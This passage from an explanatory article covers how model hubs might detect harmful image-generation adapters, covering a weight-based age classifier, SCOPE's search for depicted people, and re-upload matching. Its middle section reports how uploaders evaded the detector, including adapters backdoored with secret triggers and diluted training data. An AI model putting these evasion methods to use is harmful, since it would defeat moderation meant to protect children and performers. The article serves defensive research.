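and the leading direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Doubling every entry leaves that direction unchanged. So does moving the numbers to the second column, which corresponds to a different trigger word. An uploader can't easily change $w$ without changing what the adapter draws.

Real adapters contain more than one direction per layer, but the strongest one carried nearly all the useful information. Africa and colleagues collected it from 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave the 12,480 numbers to a simple classifier. Their adapters were all harmless, depicting either birds, textures and landscapes or artificial faces of adults, youths and children. They used age groups because age was the closest lawful substitute for the material they wanted to detect. The classifier distinguished the three age groups with a score of 0.993, compared with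 0.967 for the noise method. Across seven kinds of subject, the noise method was slightly better, at 0.986 to 0.976. Combining the two methods raised the score to at least 0.993.

A hub could train such a detector without possessing illegal material, but nobody has shown that it works on the real target. Adapters trained on children's portraits are lawful and fairly common, and a detector for apparent age would flag them too.

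### Uploaders who try to hide the content

Simple changes to the file hardly affected the age detector. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered its score from 0.992 to 0.985, and storing the weights at much lower precision lowered it to 0.990. Rescaling made no difference.

Hiding the content during training worked better. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that showed a particular age group only when the prompt contained a secret trigger, and the average detection score fell to 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. They compare the average with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so the result is less impressive than they suggest. In another test, detection scores were 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up only 5–10% of an adapter's training pictures.

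The researchers found two more ways to evade the detector, which they call moderately effective but chose not to describe. The published scores therefore somewhat overstate the detector's performance, and a determined uploader may rediscover the withheld methods. The researchers did not test adapters that change only the text encoder. Checking adapters one at a time can also miss behaviour that appears only when a user combines them. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates this with pairs of adapters that look harmless separately.

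### Finding a particular person

Screening for sexual training material does not protect an actor from the usual danger, an adapter trained on ordinary headshots. The hub has to detect that the adapter depicts her, whatever its training pictures show.

Qiu and colleagues' system, SCOPE, comes closest to this. It looks at the other side of the adapter, the inputs that activate it. The size of an adapter's response to an input $x$ is

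$$\lVert Dx \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, (v_j \cdot x)^2$$

where the vectors $v_j$ are the input directions to which the adapter responds and $\sigma_j$ is the strength of each response. SCOPE searches for words whose vectors line up with the strongest of these directions. It starts with fragments of words, joins the promising ones, and then breeds whole prompts over 100 generations, keeping those that fit best. None of this requires a picture.

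SCOPE then generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, and looks for a subject that appears consistently only with the adapter. Given an adapter of Brad Pitt and no hint about its contents, the search assembled a prompt containing "brad" and "pitt". On adapters of real people, the average distance between SCOPE's pictures and the adapter's intended subject was 0.078, where zero is a perfect match. The best competing method that also started without a hint scored 0.396. The distance is measured with CLIP, so a face recogniser would be a better test of whether the pictures show the person.

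SCOPE generates pictures, so it is unsuitable for material that is illegal to create, but this is less of an obstacle for likenesses. A hub could use face recognition to compare the shortlisted pictures with performers who had asked for protection, much as a cloning company could check uploaded clips for a watermark. The hub could then remove the adapter or edit it as LoRAShield proposes.

The directions that Africa and colleagues extract might also help detect re-uploads. They survive noise and rescaling, so a hub could store them for each adapter it bans and check new files for close matches, including slightly altered copies. Nobody seems to have tested this on likeness adapters. It would also not detect a new adapter trained to draw the actor in a different way.

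A match would show whose face or voice the adapter reproduces, but the weights contain no record of whether that person agreed to it. The game studio's licensed adapter could be almost identical to one a stranger made without permission. To host only the licensed one, a hub would need a register of permissions from performers or their agents. Civitai avoids that work with a blanket ban that covers both.
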